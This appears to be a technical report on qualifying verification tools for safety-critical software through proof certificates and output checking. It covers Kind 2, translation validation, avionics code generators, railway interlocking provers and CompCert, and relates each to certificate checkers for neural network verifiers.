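The 2016 tests covered the whole chain, on models whose properties Kind 2 could prove within five minutes. The team produced and checked a proof of the property for about 80% of the models. When they included the comparison of the two translations, this fell to about 60%. Most failures came from CVC4's limited ability to write proofs. The full chain took less than ten times as long as proving the property alone, and the comparison was one of the slowest steps. In Tinelli's earlier results, comparing the translations of a model called "microwave" took 36 seconds, while Kind 2 proved the property itself in under three seconds.

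An aircraft project can afford these times. The success rate is a bigger obstacle, especially as the accepted proofs could still contain `trust_f` steps.

### What an applicant still has to trust

Tinelli listed nine things that must be right before anyone can rely on a model checker's "yes", and five if the checker writes certificates. The table shows the two lists side by side.

| Subject | Without certificates | With certificates |
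|---|---|---|
| Logic | The model checker's logic is sound | Unchanged |
| Model | The model and properties describe the real system | Unchanged |
| Translation | The internal version matches the input model | The certificate is sufficient to show that the properties hold for the system |
| Algorithms | The model checker's methods are sound | The certificate checker is sound |
| Implementation | The model checker's code is correct | The certificate checker's code is correct |
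| Outside software | Every library and solver is correct | No separate item |
| Compilation | The compiler translates the model checker correctly | The same, for the certificate checker |
| Execution | The computer runs the model checker correctly | The same, for the certificate checker |
| Input and output | The model checker reads and reports correctly | The same, for the certificate checker |

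The count drops from nine to five partly because Tinelli combined the checker's soundness, code, compilation and execution into one item. The real gain is that these items now concern a program of a few thousand lines instead of a model checker and the solvers it calls. Certificates don't help with the second row, because a proof about a model can't cover a failure mode that an engineer left out of it.

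Tinelli did not expect certificates to replace conventional qualification entirely. In the abstract of his 2015 talk, he called shifting the whole effort to a proof checker "not realistic", because a model checker is hard to adapt for complete proofs and detailed certificates become too large. He proposed a mixture in which developers formally verify some components and make others produce proofs. The 2016 results resolve part of this objection, since Kind 2 needed few changes and most of the difficulty was in CVC4, where the gaps were.

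### A conventional qualification for comparison

Tinelli also described how a solver went through qualification in the usual way. Airbus wanted to use Alt-Ergo, a solver from French research groups, to help verify C code for the A350 airliner. The research institute Inria prepared a package for version 0.94, with 65 pages describing the qualified modules and the precise requirements for each, and about 600 tests. Inria also disabled every feature outside the qualified scope. The work took two to three person-months and would have to be repeated for any later version. As a side benefit, the developers reviewed all of the code and improved some of it.

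Two to three months is not much, so this example weakens the argument for certificates. But Alt-Ergo was an unusually good candidate because it had only about 10,000 lines of code, its structure closely followed its mathematical description, and its developers had proved the core correct in the proof assistant Coq. Tinelli considered the same process infeasible for the major solvers. The LFSC checker and its rules are about half the size of Alt-Ergo, which suggests a similar or smaller effort, although line counts are a crude guide. The applicant also would not have to repeat that effort whenever the model checker or solver changed.

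As a compromise for research tools, the survey *ESBMC* recommends qualifying a frozen version and continuing development on a separate, unqualified branch. It cites AbsInt's analyser Astrée and AdaCore's GNAT Pro compiler as examples. This suits a tool that already does what the applicant needs better than it suits fast-changing neural network verifiers. Disabling features, as Inria did, could remove the methods that make a verifier fast enough to use.

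The package for Kind 2 also followed the conventional pattern. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) notes that the package includes test cases based on the modelling language's features, and cites it as an example of what a qualification kit can contain.

### Obstacles under DO-330 and the FAA's position

The NASA study reviewed existing formal methods tools, identified obstacles to qualifying them and proposed ways around those obstacles. Several members of the team had discussed the same problems at an April 2015 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The seminar's report, *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools (Dagstuhl Seminar 15182)* by Cofer, Klein and colleagues (2015), notes that most avionics developers do not know which tools suit which problems, and that the tools require different levels of expertise to use correctly.

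The organisers' summary on Schloss Dagstuhl's page *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* describes further obstacles. A method can be sound for one type of problem and unsound for another, and the evidence for its soundness is rarely collected in one place. The organisers considered it unrealistic to expect avionics developers to write the soundness argument without expert help. Most tools also work together with tools from other organisations, as Kind 2 does with its solvers.

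The organisers also worried that if authorities held formal methods tools to a higher standard than other tools, applicants might stop using them and software quality could suffer. They told academic developers that qualification can be much simpler than what researchers would aim for. Cofer, who led the seminar with three others, saw a mismatch between the evidence that qualification requires and the best way to establish that a formal methods tool is correct. He suggested that DO-330 might need a version adapted to formal methods.

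Kind 2's package was not part of a project that needed approval, so no authority had to accept or reject it. NASA published the material to help authorities and applicants. It also commissioned a parallel study in which Kestrel Technology, with Honeywell as a subcontractor, simulated the qualification of the model checker Java PathFinder and of CodeHawk, which analyses programs without running them.

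NASA credits the FAA with encouraging both studies, and Mebsout and Tinelli name the agency as a funder of the work on Kind 2. But NASA's accounts of the studies include no FAA judgement on the results. The Dagstuhl seminar's list of 28 participants includes a NASA researcher but nobody from the FAA or EASA.

### What carries over to neural networks

Kind 2's chain is a precedent for requiring the optimiser behind the APTP checker to produce proofs of its answers. Like Kind 2's k and φ, an APTP file records the result of the search and leaves the detailed reasoning to a solver. The Iowa team also had a small program check the solver's proofs. For a neural network, those proofs could be Farkas multipliers.

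CVC4's proofs had gaps in two places, arithmetic and simplification. Neural network verifiers have an advantage in arithmetic because Farkas multipliers cover all the arithmetic in a leaf. Simplification is missing from PICID's proofs too.

Comparing two translations could cover part of that gap. Two independently written programs could read the same network file and each produce a query before any simplification. A feed-forward network is mostly a list of weights, so it should be possible to compare the two queries almost line by line, without the equivalence proof that was so demanding for Kind 2. Comparing queries after simplification would be much harder because the verifier would have to analyze two networks at once, which for ACAS Xu means 600 ReLU units instead of 300. It would make more sense to compare the unsimplified queries and have the verifier record each simplification as a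 proof step.

The induction does not apply to a feed-forward network, because the network computes its output in a single pass. This also means that certificates are large for a different reason. Even for the hardest model in Tinelli's table, φ had fewer than a hundred conditions, and checking was slow because k was large. Marabou's ACAS Xu certificates are large because they have thousands of leaves, and Kind 2's methods for reducing k do not reduce the number of leaves. A network that controls an aircraft over many steps would be closer to Kind 2's problem. Its certificate would need a statement φ about the aircraft and the network together, and proving that φ still holds after each step would require its own case tree.

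## Where has checking a tool's output already replaced trust in the tool?

The Kind 2 team only simulated a qualification, so no product depended on the result, but engineers in other fields have gone further. Avionics suppliers use qualified tools to check the output of unqualified code generators, and a metro supplier uses a model checker that logs its proofs for a separate program to check. Both practices build on an older idea from compiler research of checking every run of a translator instead of proving the translator correct. The metro case comes closest to a certificate for a neural network.

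### Checking every run of a compiler

In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed showing after each run that the code a compiler produced does what the source program requires, instead of proving the compiler itself correct. Proving a compiler correct is a huge task, and even a minor change to the compiler means redoing the proof. They warn that this tends to freeze the compiler's design.

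Their compiler translated Signal, a language for control programs that react to inputs step by step, into C. One of their example programs counts down. It reads a number, outputs it, and then outputs one less at every step until it reaches 1, when it reads the next number. Given 3 and then 5, it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The C version repeats five steps, in which ZN holds the previous output and starts at 1:

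1. Set h2 to true if ZN ≤ 1, and to false otherwise.
2. If h2 is true, read a new number into FB.
3. Set N to FB if h2 is true, and to ZN − 1 if it is false.
4. Output N.
5. Copy N into ZN.

Before comparing the two programs, Pnueli and colleagues give them a common semantics, describing each as a set of variables, a condition on the starting state, and a rule for which state may follow which. One transition covers a whole round of the countdown in the Signal version but only a single statement in the C version, where an extra variable records which statement comes next.

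A refinement mapping then turns each state of the C program into a state of the Signal program. Partway through a round, the C variables hold a mix of old and new values, so the mapping marks them as absent. Just after the output, N and ZN have the same values in both programs, and the mapping copies them. It also copies FB in the rounds that read a new number.

The C code is a correct translation if the mapping turns each of its runs into a run that the Signal program allows. To prove this for runs of any length, the method needs an invariant, a statement that holds in every state the C program can reach. There are five proof obligations:

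- The invariant holds at the start.
- Every transition of the C program preserves the invariant.
- The C program's starting state maps to a valid starting state of the Signal program.
- From any state that satisfies the invariant, every transition of the C program maps to one that the Signal program allows, which may be an idle one.
- The mapping never alters an observable value. It either carries the value over or marks it as absent.

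In the proposed tool, a program called the analyser works out the invariant and the mapping, proves the obligations and writes a proof script. A second program, simple enough to be almost "verifiable by inspection", checks the script. The analyser can work without human help because this compiler always arranges its C code in the same five stages, which makes it predictable where the values should match. However, each compiler needs its own analyser.

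If the analyser cannot establish the match, it produces a counterexample, which Pnueli and colleagues treat as evidence that the compiler is faulty. But a proof can also fail when the C code is correct, because the analyser may produce an invariant that is too weak. For example, if the invariant left out the fact that ZN holds the previous output, the fourth obligation would have to cover a state in which the previous output was 3 but ZN is 7. From that state the C code outputs 6, while the Signal program requires 2, so the proof would fail. This would be a false alarm, because the C program never reaches such a state.

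A false alarm holds up correct code until an engineer resolves it. The engineer can trace the counterexample, see that it starts from an impossible state, and add the missing fact to the invariant. This repair is safe because a false addition would break one of the first two obligations. If nobody finds a suitable invariant, the project has to review and test that code in the ordinary way. Neural network verifiers have an advantage here because they write certificates from their own search, whereas the analyser has to reconstruct from outside why the translation is right.

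The method works on programs of realistic size. CVT, a later tool for the same language, validated the code generated from a 6,000-line turbine control program that the engine maker SNECMA had developed as a case study. *Modular Translation Validation of a Full-sized Synchronous Compiler using Off-the-shelf Verification Tools*, by Ngo, Talpin and colleagues, applies the same principle to a 20-year-old code generator with 500,000 lines of C. Its proofs rely on the general-purpose solver Yices, so Yices must also be trusted unless something checks its answers. CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, also validates the results of some of its steps instead of proving those steps correct.

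These were research projects, so they showed that the technique works but not that an authority would give credit for it. Translation validation also proves something different from a neural network certificate. It shows that two versions of a program agree, so if the Signal program is wrong, a faithful translation is wrong too. A certificate shows that the network meets a requirement, because a trained network has no source program for engineers to review.

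### Unqualified code generators in avionics

Avionics suppliers face the compiler problem when they generate source code from design models. A code generator could insert an error into the airborne software, so it falls under criterion 1 and needs TQL-1 at software level A. Pothon describes four arrangements in which the applicant leaves the generator unqualified and uses a second tool to check its code:

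| Arrangement | What the second tool produces | Who or what makes the comparison | What the applicant qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another version of the source code | A program | The second generator and the comparison program, as one tool |
| 2 | Another version of the source code | Human reviewers | The second generator |
| 3 | A version that is easier to review, which people then verify | A program | The comparison program |
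| 4 | A design model rebuilt from the source code | A program, which compares it with the original model | The rebuilding tool and the comparison program, as one tool |

In all four cases, the qualified part needs only TQL-5, even at level A, provided the applicant claims credit only for verifying the source code. An applicant can therefore replace the most demanding level of qualification with the least demanding. The incentive is weaker for a neural network verifier, which already needs only TQL-5 or TQL-4. A certificate checker does not lower that level, so its benefits have to come from being smaller and changing less often than the verifier.

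Pothon finds some of the four less useful than others. The second is no simpler than the first. The third makes sense only if the extra version is easier to review, but the comparison program works only if the two versions are very similar, so both take about the same effort to review. The fourth is a technical variation on the first and must meet the same requirements.

Even the first arrangement is harder than it looks. Two versions of the source code can agree without satisfying the design, so agreement by itself meets none of DO-178C's objectives. The applicant has to write tool operational requirements for every error that the second tool must catch. For example, a requirement for each element of the design model would state that the tool reports an error if the source code is not exactly the expected sequence. The requirements must also cover code that corresponds to nothing in the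 model, and the test cases must include every permitted combination of model elements. Pothon thinks these requirements may be more complex than those for a code generator.

Comparing source code with a model does not meet every objective, because it does not establish worst-case execution time, memory use or the effects of floating-point arithmetic. Traceability requires at least a review of the generator's log. Pothon concludes that the approach has succeeded for configuration files and databases, where the applicant can define the full content of the output in advance. For functional code, applicants usually need several tools and manual reviews and analyses.

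A neural network certificate is more like configuration data than functional code. It may contain millions of numbers, but the format defines the role of each one precisely, and a short list of rules determines whether the checker should accept the certificate. Operational requirements should therefore be much easier to write for a checker than for a tool that evaluates source code.

The loss of test credit also matters less for a neural network verifier than for a code generator. Qualifying a code generator includes testing the code it produces from a representative set of models, and these tests can replace some tests of the airborne software. Qualifying a neural network verifier involves running it on sample queries, which tests the verifier but not the network in the aircraft, so an applicant who leaves the verifier unqualified gives up no tests of the network.

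Some commercial products follow this approach. *ASTERIOS Checker* describes a tool for ASTERIOS, a system for designing, generating and running safety-critical real-time software. Developers qualify the checker under DO-330, and this lets them use a relatively complex code generator for software at the highest level. Simulink Code Inspector, from MathWorks, compares C code with the Simulink model it came from. It matches the model's blocks and settings with the operations and data in the code, and reports whatever it cannot match.

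Neither product adds anything to the airborne software, so on Pothon's analysis each would need only TQL-5 or TQL-4, depending on the credit claimed. The applicant would still have to establish execution time and memory use separately, and show that the design model meets the requirements above it. Unlike a certificate checker, which confirms a mathematical argument, these products confirm that two descriptions correspond. But they are commercial examples of the arrangement a neural network applicant would propose, in which a qualified tool checks the output of a complex, unqualified one.

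### Tool classes in railway signalling

In railway signalling, the tool whose correctness is in doubt is itself a verifier. An interlocking is the system that sets signals and switches so that trains cannot collide or derail. European suppliers have developed its software under the standard EN 50128. The successor to that standard, EN 50716, covers both signalling and onboard software and still requires users to classify and qualify their tools, according to MathWorks' *Railway Systems*. The integrity levels in EN 50716 run from Basic Integrity to SIL 4, the most demanding.

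EN 50128 sorts tools into three classes:

- T1: the tool's output cannot affect the executable software. A text editor for requirements is an example.
- T2: the tool supports testing or verification. It could fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one.
- T3: the tool's output contributes directly or indirectly to the executable software, as a compiler's does.

A neural network verifier would belong to T2. This class covers both criterion 2 and criterion 3 in DO-178C, so dropping tests because of a proof does not move the tool to a stricter class. The user of a T2 tool must identify how the tool could fail and what prevents or catches each failure.

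Proof checking is one way to answer that question, but the T2 class does not require it. The certificate *CodeSonar Static Analysis Tool* (2023), from the assessment company exida, gives a T2 rating for SIL 4 to a program that reports defects and coding guideline violations. A T2 rating therefore does not by itself show that an assessor accepted a checked proof in place of a trusted verifier; whether one did depends on how the tool works.

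### Systerel Smart Solver

Breton and Fonteneau explain in *S3* that it is very difficult to show by reviews and tests that a complete model checker is correct. The French company Systerel therefore listed every place where a bug in its model checker, Systerel Smart Solver (S3), could lead to a false proof, and added a protection for each.

S3 reads a model of the interlocking and its safety requirements in a language called HLL. A simple requirement could be that two incompatible signals are never open at the same time. Breton and Fonteneau recommend requirements that rule out accidents as directly as possible, such as that no part of the track is ever reachable by two trains at once. A program called an expander translates the model and requirements into a much smaller language, LLL, which has only true-or-false variables and a few logical operations. S3 then looks for a proof by induction,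 as Kind 2 does.

A certifiable run goes through the following steps:

1. Two translators turn the interlocking into HLL. Independent teams write them in different programming languages, and where possible one starts from the design and the other from the code.
2. Two independent expanders turn the results into LLL.
3. Another program, the equivalence-constructor, combines the two LLL models and gives them the same inputs. S3 proves that their outputs always match.
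4. Both expanders process the model together with the safety requirements, and S3 proves that these two results match as well.
5. S3 proves the safety requirements on one of the models.
6. S3 logs its proofs, and a separate proof-checker examines the logs.

The third step is the technique the Iowa team used to compare Kind 2's translation with JKind's. To make the proof manageable, S3 needs a list of intermediate points where the two models should agree, and it proves along the way that they do. If one translator starts from the design and the other from the code, this step is also a form of translation validation, because it shows that the code generator worked correctly for this system. Breton and Fonteneau say the user can then drop the activities that normally establish this.

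The log contains a proof by resolution, a rule that combines two statements by cancelling a term that appears in one and is negated in the other. For example, "A or B" and "not A or C" together imply "B or C". The proof is complete when the steps lead to a contradiction. The proof-checker confirms that the log starts from the LLL file that S3 received, that each step follows from earlier ones, and that the log covers every requirement. A checker for Marabou's certificates does a similar job, but it adds up inequalities instead of cancelling logical terms.

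Some parts of the chain have no second version. If a bug made the equivalence-constructor compare a model with itself, for example, the third step would always succeed. Systerel addresses such risks conventionally. It developed its tools with full specifications, design documents and validation records, and independent experts reviewed the documents that define each translation. A separate team normally reviews the safety requirements and the assumptions about how trains behave.

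S3 is therefore not a pure example of an untrusted verifier with a trusted checker. An applicant who proposed a university's verifier with no development records would be going further than Systerel did. But the case for trusting the proof search depends mainly on the checker, and that part of the argument should also apply to the university's verifier.

### Which installations used checked proofs

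Breton and Fonteneau report that S3 has already served as a T2 tool under EN 50128:2011, but they do not name the assessor. They also describe a trial on a metro interlocking for a large, unnamed railway company. The test station had 249 routes, 69 switches and 199 signals, and its code contained 10,801 logical equations and 712 timers. S3 proved all the safety requirements in about a minute on a desktop processor. The project took about four person-months, including developing a custom translator, and found bugs in the interlocking, which had not yet been validated.

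Alstom, a train and signalling manufacturer, later adopted S3. *Interlocking Formal Verification at Alstom Signalling* (Parillaud, Fonteneau and Belmonte, 2019) describes its use on several metro lines, including ones in Amsterdam, Lusail and Guadalajara. Verifying the larger stations, which had up to 1,312 routes, took up to 24 hours of processor time. The team formalised 114 properties. They found three errors in the station data and one unlikely error in the signalling principles. After they corrected these, S3 proved every property.

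Parillaud and colleagues say that the proof can replace an interlocking's safety-related tests, which make up about 30% of the tests it requires. Pothon allows less than this for unqualified code generators in aviation, but Alstom's position is closer to that of an applicant with a checker qualified under criterion 2. The team describes S3 as compatible with T2 certification, which is a weaker claim than saying that an assessor has certified it.

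Prover Technology, a Swedish company, has the longer record. UNIFE's *PROVER Technology AB*, the company's entry in a rail industry catalogue, states that TÜV NORD, an outside assessor, certified Prover Certifier as a T2 tool for SIL 4 under both EN 50128 and EN 50716. Borälv (2018), in *Interlocking Design Automation Using Prover Trident*, explains that Prover's safety assessment covers the design, the source code and the binary code, using a verification toolset independent of the tools that produce them. A neural network certificate, by contrast, covers only the network description that the checker reads.

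The work on Paris metro line 3bis links Prover's tools most directly to proof certificates. Behnia, Mammar and colleagues proved that an interlocking in service there prevents collisions and derailments. Prover's engine was extended for this project to produce "certified proofs" that engineers could use instead of tests in a SIL 4 qualification. *Formal verification of RATP interlocking systems*, a project page from the French engineering company CLEARSY, reports a SIL 4 certification for a set of proof tools built around the same engine for Thales interlockings.

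The operator, RATP, encouraged this work. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016), by the head of RATP's reliability and safety division, traces the policy to a train control system of the late 1980s. On-site tests revealed unsafe behaviour after validation had finished, and a formal proof done by hand helped engineers fix bugs that the test campaigns had missed. European procurement rules later prevented RATP from requiring a particular formal method, so its tenders asked for that method or one with equivalent proving capacity. RATP also gave Prover Certifier to suppliers that did not use formal proof in their own development.

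| Installation | Tool | Who used it | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris line 3bis, interlocking | Prover's engine, extended to give certified proofs | Behnia and colleagues | Proof of no collision and no derailment |
| Paris lines 1, 3bis and 11, interlockings | Proof tools built around Prover's engine | CLEARSY, for RATP | SIL 4 certification of the tools; trials on data from lines 3bis and 11 |
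| Paris line 3, trackside train control | Prover Certifier | Ansaldo | RATP found the approach effective |
| Paris lines 1, 4, 8 and 12, interlockings | Prover Certifier | Thales | RATP found the approach effective |
| Amsterdam, Lusail, Guadalajara and other metros, interlockings | Systerel Smart Solver | Alstom | Proof of all properties after corrections |

RATP eventually began to run such proofs itself, independently of its suppliers' validation. Bonvoisin reports that each use revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed, and that replacing validation tests with proof cut the overall validation workload by roughly 25%. The first use on a system costs about as much as conventional assessment, because engineers must adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working. The savings come from rerunning the proof after later changes.

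This is good evidence that a demanding operator and an assessment body will accept formal proofs for software at the highest integrity level, but weaker evidence about proof checking. Most of the accounts come from the tools' suppliers and users, and they do not include the assessors' reasoning, so it is unclear how much the logged proofs contributed compared with the development records and years of use. RATP also wanted formal proof from the start, whereas an aviation applicant would have to persuade an authority that has not asked for it.

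### A checker with its own correctness proof

A more recent railway project is closer to the arrangement proposed for neural networks. Bryant, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Assurance for Railway Interlockings*, built a checker for proofs from Z3, a large general-purpose solver not written for railway certification. The team includes an engineer from the signalling supplier Siemens Mobility. They wrote the checker in the proof assistant Rocq, proved it correct there, and extracted a program from the proof.

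Full resolution proofs can be too long to store, so Z3 writes a shorter log that records only the conclusion of most steps. To verify such a step, the checker assumes that the conclusion is false and looks for a contradiction by following forced consequences. Unlike the solver, it never has to guess a value and backtrack. Suppose the log already contains "A or B" and "A or not B", and the next step concludes "A". The checker assumes "not A". The first statement then forces B to be true, and the second forces it to be false, so the step is valid.

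Z3 also rewrites complicated formulas into simple "or" statements before it searches. The log includes these steps, and Bryant and colleagues proved that all eight rewriting patterns Z3 uses are valid. So, at least for pure logic, a solver can record the kind of step that PICID leaves out of its proofs, and a verified program can check it.

The team tried the checker on an industrial interlocking with 75,000 true-or-false variables, and it validated every log. The inductive proofs produced six logs of about 29,000 steps, which took an average of 45 seconds each to check. A second kind of proof, which covers only runs up to a fixed length, produced 13 logs of more than 500,000 steps, which took an average of over 13 hours each. Signalling and aircraft projects could still accommodate that checking time.

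The correctness proof guarantees only that the conclusions of a valid log follow from its assumptions. The checker accepts those assumptions without checking them, because they represent the original query. This matters for certification because someone still has to confirm that the assumptions match the query. Systerel's proof-checker does this for S3. Bryant and colleagues intend their checker to support SIL 4 certification but do not report that an assessor has accepted it.

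### How signalling proofs differ from proofs about networks

Almost all the values in interlocking software are true or false, so a model can reproduce the software exactly, without rounding. The main exception is time. In the S3 trial, the model let each timer run out at any moment after it started. This covers every possible duration, but the proof then depends on engineers having chosen suitable durations. A neural network, by contrast, consists almost entirely of arithmetic, which the aircraft's computer rounds.

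Network proofs are also harder to find relative to the size of the system. S3 took about a minute on an interlocking with more than 10,000 equations, while PICID averaged about ten minutes on the ACAS Xu properties it proved, for networks with only 300 ReLU units. One reason is that signalling engineers can help by writing lemmas, intermediate facts about the interlocking that make its properties provable by induction. The Alstom team wrote 533 of them, which was possible because the variables stand for routes, signals and switches, and the engineers knew why the design was safe. The hidden units of a trained network have no such meanings, so the verifier has to find every intermediate fact itself, and the certificates grow long.

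Each S3 proof covers the interlocking for one station, so a different track layout needs a new proof, just as a retrained network needs new certificates. Signalling suppliers accept this because the safety requirements stay the same and most of the process is automatic, although they sometimes have to revise the lemmas for a new station. A neural network verifier needs no lemmas from engineers, but it has to start a new search for the retrained network and is not guaranteed to find a proof in the time available.

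## What did it take to qualify CompCert, a compiler proved correct?

A correctness proof like the one for Bryant and colleagues' railway checker helps an applicant only if an authority gives it some weight. The best evidence on this comes from CompCert, a C compiler that researchers at the French institute Inria and their partners developed along with a machine-checked proof of its correctness. By 2018, a maker of diesel engines for nuclear power plants had qualified CompCert for an engine control unit. In early 2026, AbsInt, the German company that sells the compiler, announced its qualification for an airliner computer. Both times the proof was only one part of a full qualification, but it let the users do things they would not have risked with an ordinary compiler.

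### What the theorem guarantees

A compiler can turn a correct source program into wrong machine code without warning. *Trust in compilers, code generators, and software verification tools* (Leroy, 2018) cites a three-year study that tested C compilers with random programs. The researchers reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

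CompCert's theorem rules this out for the stages of compilation that it covers. It defines a program's behaviour as whether the program finishes, fails or runs forever, together with all its input and output actions along the way. For every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour b, the theorem states:

If CompCert successfully compiles a source program, every possible behavior of the compiled code either matches or improves on some possible behavior of that program.

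CompCert's theorem does not require the compiled program to have every behaviour of the source program. Suppose a C program adds the results of two functions, one of which prints "f" and the other "g". C lets the compiler choose which function runs first, so the source program may print "fg" or "gf". CompCert always chooses the second function, so the compiled program can only print "gf". This satisfies the theorem because "gf" is one of the source program's allowed behaviours.

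"Improves" refers to errors for which C defines no result, such as writing to the third element of an array that has only two. The compiled program might overwrite other data and crash, or it might finish normally. CompCert might also delete the write if the program never uses the array afterwards. The theorem allows all of these outcomes, so it protects only programs free of such errors, and the user has to show separately that a program has none.

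The guarantee also depends on CompCert finishing without an error. If it fails to compile a program, it produces no machine code, so there is no incorrect code to install in the aircraft. A rejected neural network certificate is harmless for the same reason.

CompCert works in 20 passes, each of which makes a limited change to the program. The team proved 15 results, one for each pass between the parsed C program and the assembly code, and joined them into a single theorem (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016, *CompCert*). Each result shows that the steps of the pass's output correspond to steps of its input. These proofs cover all programs, whereas translation validation has to establish the match again for each one. The work took six person-years and about 100,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), of which only about 15% are the compiler itself.

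### What lies outside the proof

Leroy and colleagues list three things that the proof does not cover:

- The formal definitions of C and of assembly language. If one of them is wrong, the proof is about the wrong language.
- The parsing phase, which turns the text of a C program into CompCert's internal form. The grammar-based parser has a proof of its own, but the preprocessor, which expands macros, and the later type-checking step do not.
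- Assembling and linking, which turn CompCert's assembly code into an executable file. Other suppliers' programs do this.

They expect ordinary test suites to be able to check these parts, since the steps are fairly simple and include none of the optimisations that make compilers hard to test. They also provide an interpreter, proved correct in Coq, so that engineers can check the definition of C by running test programs directly under it.

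At the highest assurance levels, an authority may also ask about the tools that build CompCert. Coq translates the verified source into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler produces the program that users run. In 2016 the team was experimenting with running CompCert inside Coq, which avoids both steps. That method is much slower, but fast enough to confirm selected runs of the normal version.

These limits have allowed bugs in CompCert, including some that could have produced wrong code without warning. A July 2023 release fixed minor issues in the unverified front end, according to the project's news page.

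### Where CompCert checks results instead

Some of CompCert's algorithms have no proof, even though the theorem covers their results. The main example is register allocation, which decides which variable goes in which register at each point in a program. A program may use hundreds of variables, but a processor has only a few dozen registers, its fastest storage, and good allocation methods are complicated. Version 2.0, released in June 2013, introduced an allocator whose results CompCert checks on every run. Leroy's *Formal Proofs of Code Generation and Verification Tools* (2014) describes the allocator as untrusted. A second pass, the validator, checks the allocator's results by working out which variables equal which registers and memory locations. Of the two, only the validator has a proof.

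Suppose a program computes s = a + b and then t = s × a, with a in register r3 and b in r4. If the allocator puts s in r3, the sum overwrites a before the multiplication uses it. The validator starts with the equalities a = r3 and b = r4. After the addition it has s = r3 and b = r4, and no register holds a. The multiplication reads r3 for the value of a, so the validator rejects the allocation and compilation fails. If the allocator puts s in r4 instead, the equalities after the addition are a = r3 and s = r4, and the multiplication is correct.

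This is a small-scale version, within a single program, of the arrangement proposed for neural networks. The developers can replace the allocator without changing the proof, as long as the validator can still check its results. In his 2018 talk, Leroy therefore leaves the allocator out of the trusted base, although it is handwritten and unproved.

Verasco, a related project, uses certificates even closer to those for neural networks. It looks for run-time errors in C code and is proved sound in Coq. A separate library does most of its calculations on linear inequalities and returns certificates based on Farkas' lemma, which validators proved correct in Coq then check. Researchers have therefore been able to build proved checkers for this kind of certificate since at least 2014. But Verasco was still a prototype in 2018, taking about ten seconds to analyse 100 lines of code, so it is weak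 evidence of what an authority would accept.

For assembling and linking, AbsInt developed a separate program called Valex, which compares the finished executable with the assembly code that CompCert holds in memory. CompCert writes its internal version to a file. Valex then translates the executable's machine code back into instructions and checks several things:

- Every compiled function is present, unless CompCert removed it, and its instructions and their arguments match.
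- Every variable has the right size and starting value.
- Each name refers to the same address wherever it occurs.
- Functions and variables are in the intended sections of the file.

Valex can catch mistakes made by the assembler or linker. It can also catch mistakes CompCert makes when printing its assembly code as text, because it starts its comparison from the code before printing. It cannot catch errors already in that code, which is the part the theorem covers. In 2018, Valex supported only PowerPC processors and two toolchains for assembling and linking.

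### How Airbus managed without a qualified compiler

Airbus began to study CompCert because its existing method for level A flight control software was safe but produced slow code. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, 2011), by engineers and researchers from Airbus, Inria and a Toulouse laboratory, describes that method. Airbus had bought its compiler from a supplier and did not know its inner workings well enough to qualify it, so it had to verify the compiler's output.

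Checking all the machine code by hand would have been too slow and expensive. The source code came from a generator that assembled it from a limited library of building blocks, such as additions, filters and delays. Airbus switched off the compiler's optimisations so that each block always produced one of a few known patterns of instructions. Engineers tested each pattern thoroughly once. After every compilation, they only needed an automatic check, which a program could do, that each block in the output matched a tested pattern.

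Airbus used this method for the most critical class of airborne software, which makes it a stronger precedent for output checking than a research demonstration. But keeping the compiled code predictable enough to check can make it slower. Adding two numbers took four instructions, because the code had to fetch both inputs from memory and store the result. An optimising compiler could keep the values in registers and use one instruction. In Airbus's trial on about 2,500 files, CompCert reduced the estimated worst-case execution time by 12.0%. The existing compiler reduced it by 18.4% with all optimisations on, but the checking method then failed because the code patterns were no longer predictable. Neural network verifiers have likewise had to give up some of their fastest techniques to produce proofs that can be checked.

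Bedin França and colleagues saw two ways to use CompCert's proof. The first was for Airbus to qualify the whole compiler, which would have to meet level A standards for planning, development, verification and documentation. They called this a new approach that would take intensive effort to win the authorities' trust. The second, still under discussion at the time, was to leave the compiler unqualified and use its proofs in additional automatic analyses to show that a particular compilation was correct.

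The proof meets only some of the requirements of the first option. It gives strong evidence for verification, and the theorem states precisely what the compiler must do. But a proof contains no development plan or record of who changed which file, and it cannot establish that the compiler suits a particular project. DO-330 calls for evidence of all these things, so a developer with a perfect theorem would still have to write most of the documents. Leroy's 2018 talk lists the use of Coq proofs in tool qualification as a question for future work.

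In some industries, a compiler can be qualified without a proof of correctness. AdaCore reports that it qualified a conventional C compiler for Alstom's railway systems as a T3 tool, the most demanding class in EN 50128.

### The nuclear qualification

Leroy's talk points to the control unit for diesel engines that MTU Friedrichshafen makes to drive emergency generators in nuclear power plants. If the grid fails, a plant may need these generators, which supply up to 7 megawatts each, to keep its control and cooling systems running. The control unit's software had to comply with IEC 60880, the standard for the most safety-critical software in nuclear plants. The paper *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) describes how MTU replaced its previous compiler. The team included people from MTU, AbsInt and Inria, so the account comes from the user and the developers rather than the assessor.

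MTU's previous compiler had a good record, but new bugs appeared from time to time. Engineers had to assess each one and sometimes change their code or review checklists. Once the supplier stopped supporting the version MTU used, both of MTU's options were expensive. It could pay the supplier to check whether newly discovered bugs affected the old version, or qualify a newer version with a commercial test suite.

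The company requires three kinds of evidence for any critical tool: a structured development process, good experience from users, and validation that the tool works reliably. It applied the same three requirements to CompCert. The proof therefore had to fit into an existing scheme, mainly as evidence for validation. MTU divided the path from source code to executable into stages and chose a different kind of evidence for each:

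| Stage | Program used | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding macros | GCC | A test suite covering the features that MTU's coding rules allow |
| Compiling | CompCert | The correctness proof, with a public test suite for the parts outside it |
| Assembling and linking | GCC | Comparison by Valex, long use elsewhere, and indirect coverage by the test suite |

Two more tools supported the argument. RuleChecker confirmed that the source code used only the permitted features, which reduced the number of cases the tests had to cover. Astrée, the analyser that includes RuleChecker, looked for undefined behaviour, so that the source code would meet the condition in CompCert's theorem. Because the argument relied on Astrée and Valex, MTU had to qualify them too, using the same three kinds of evidence.

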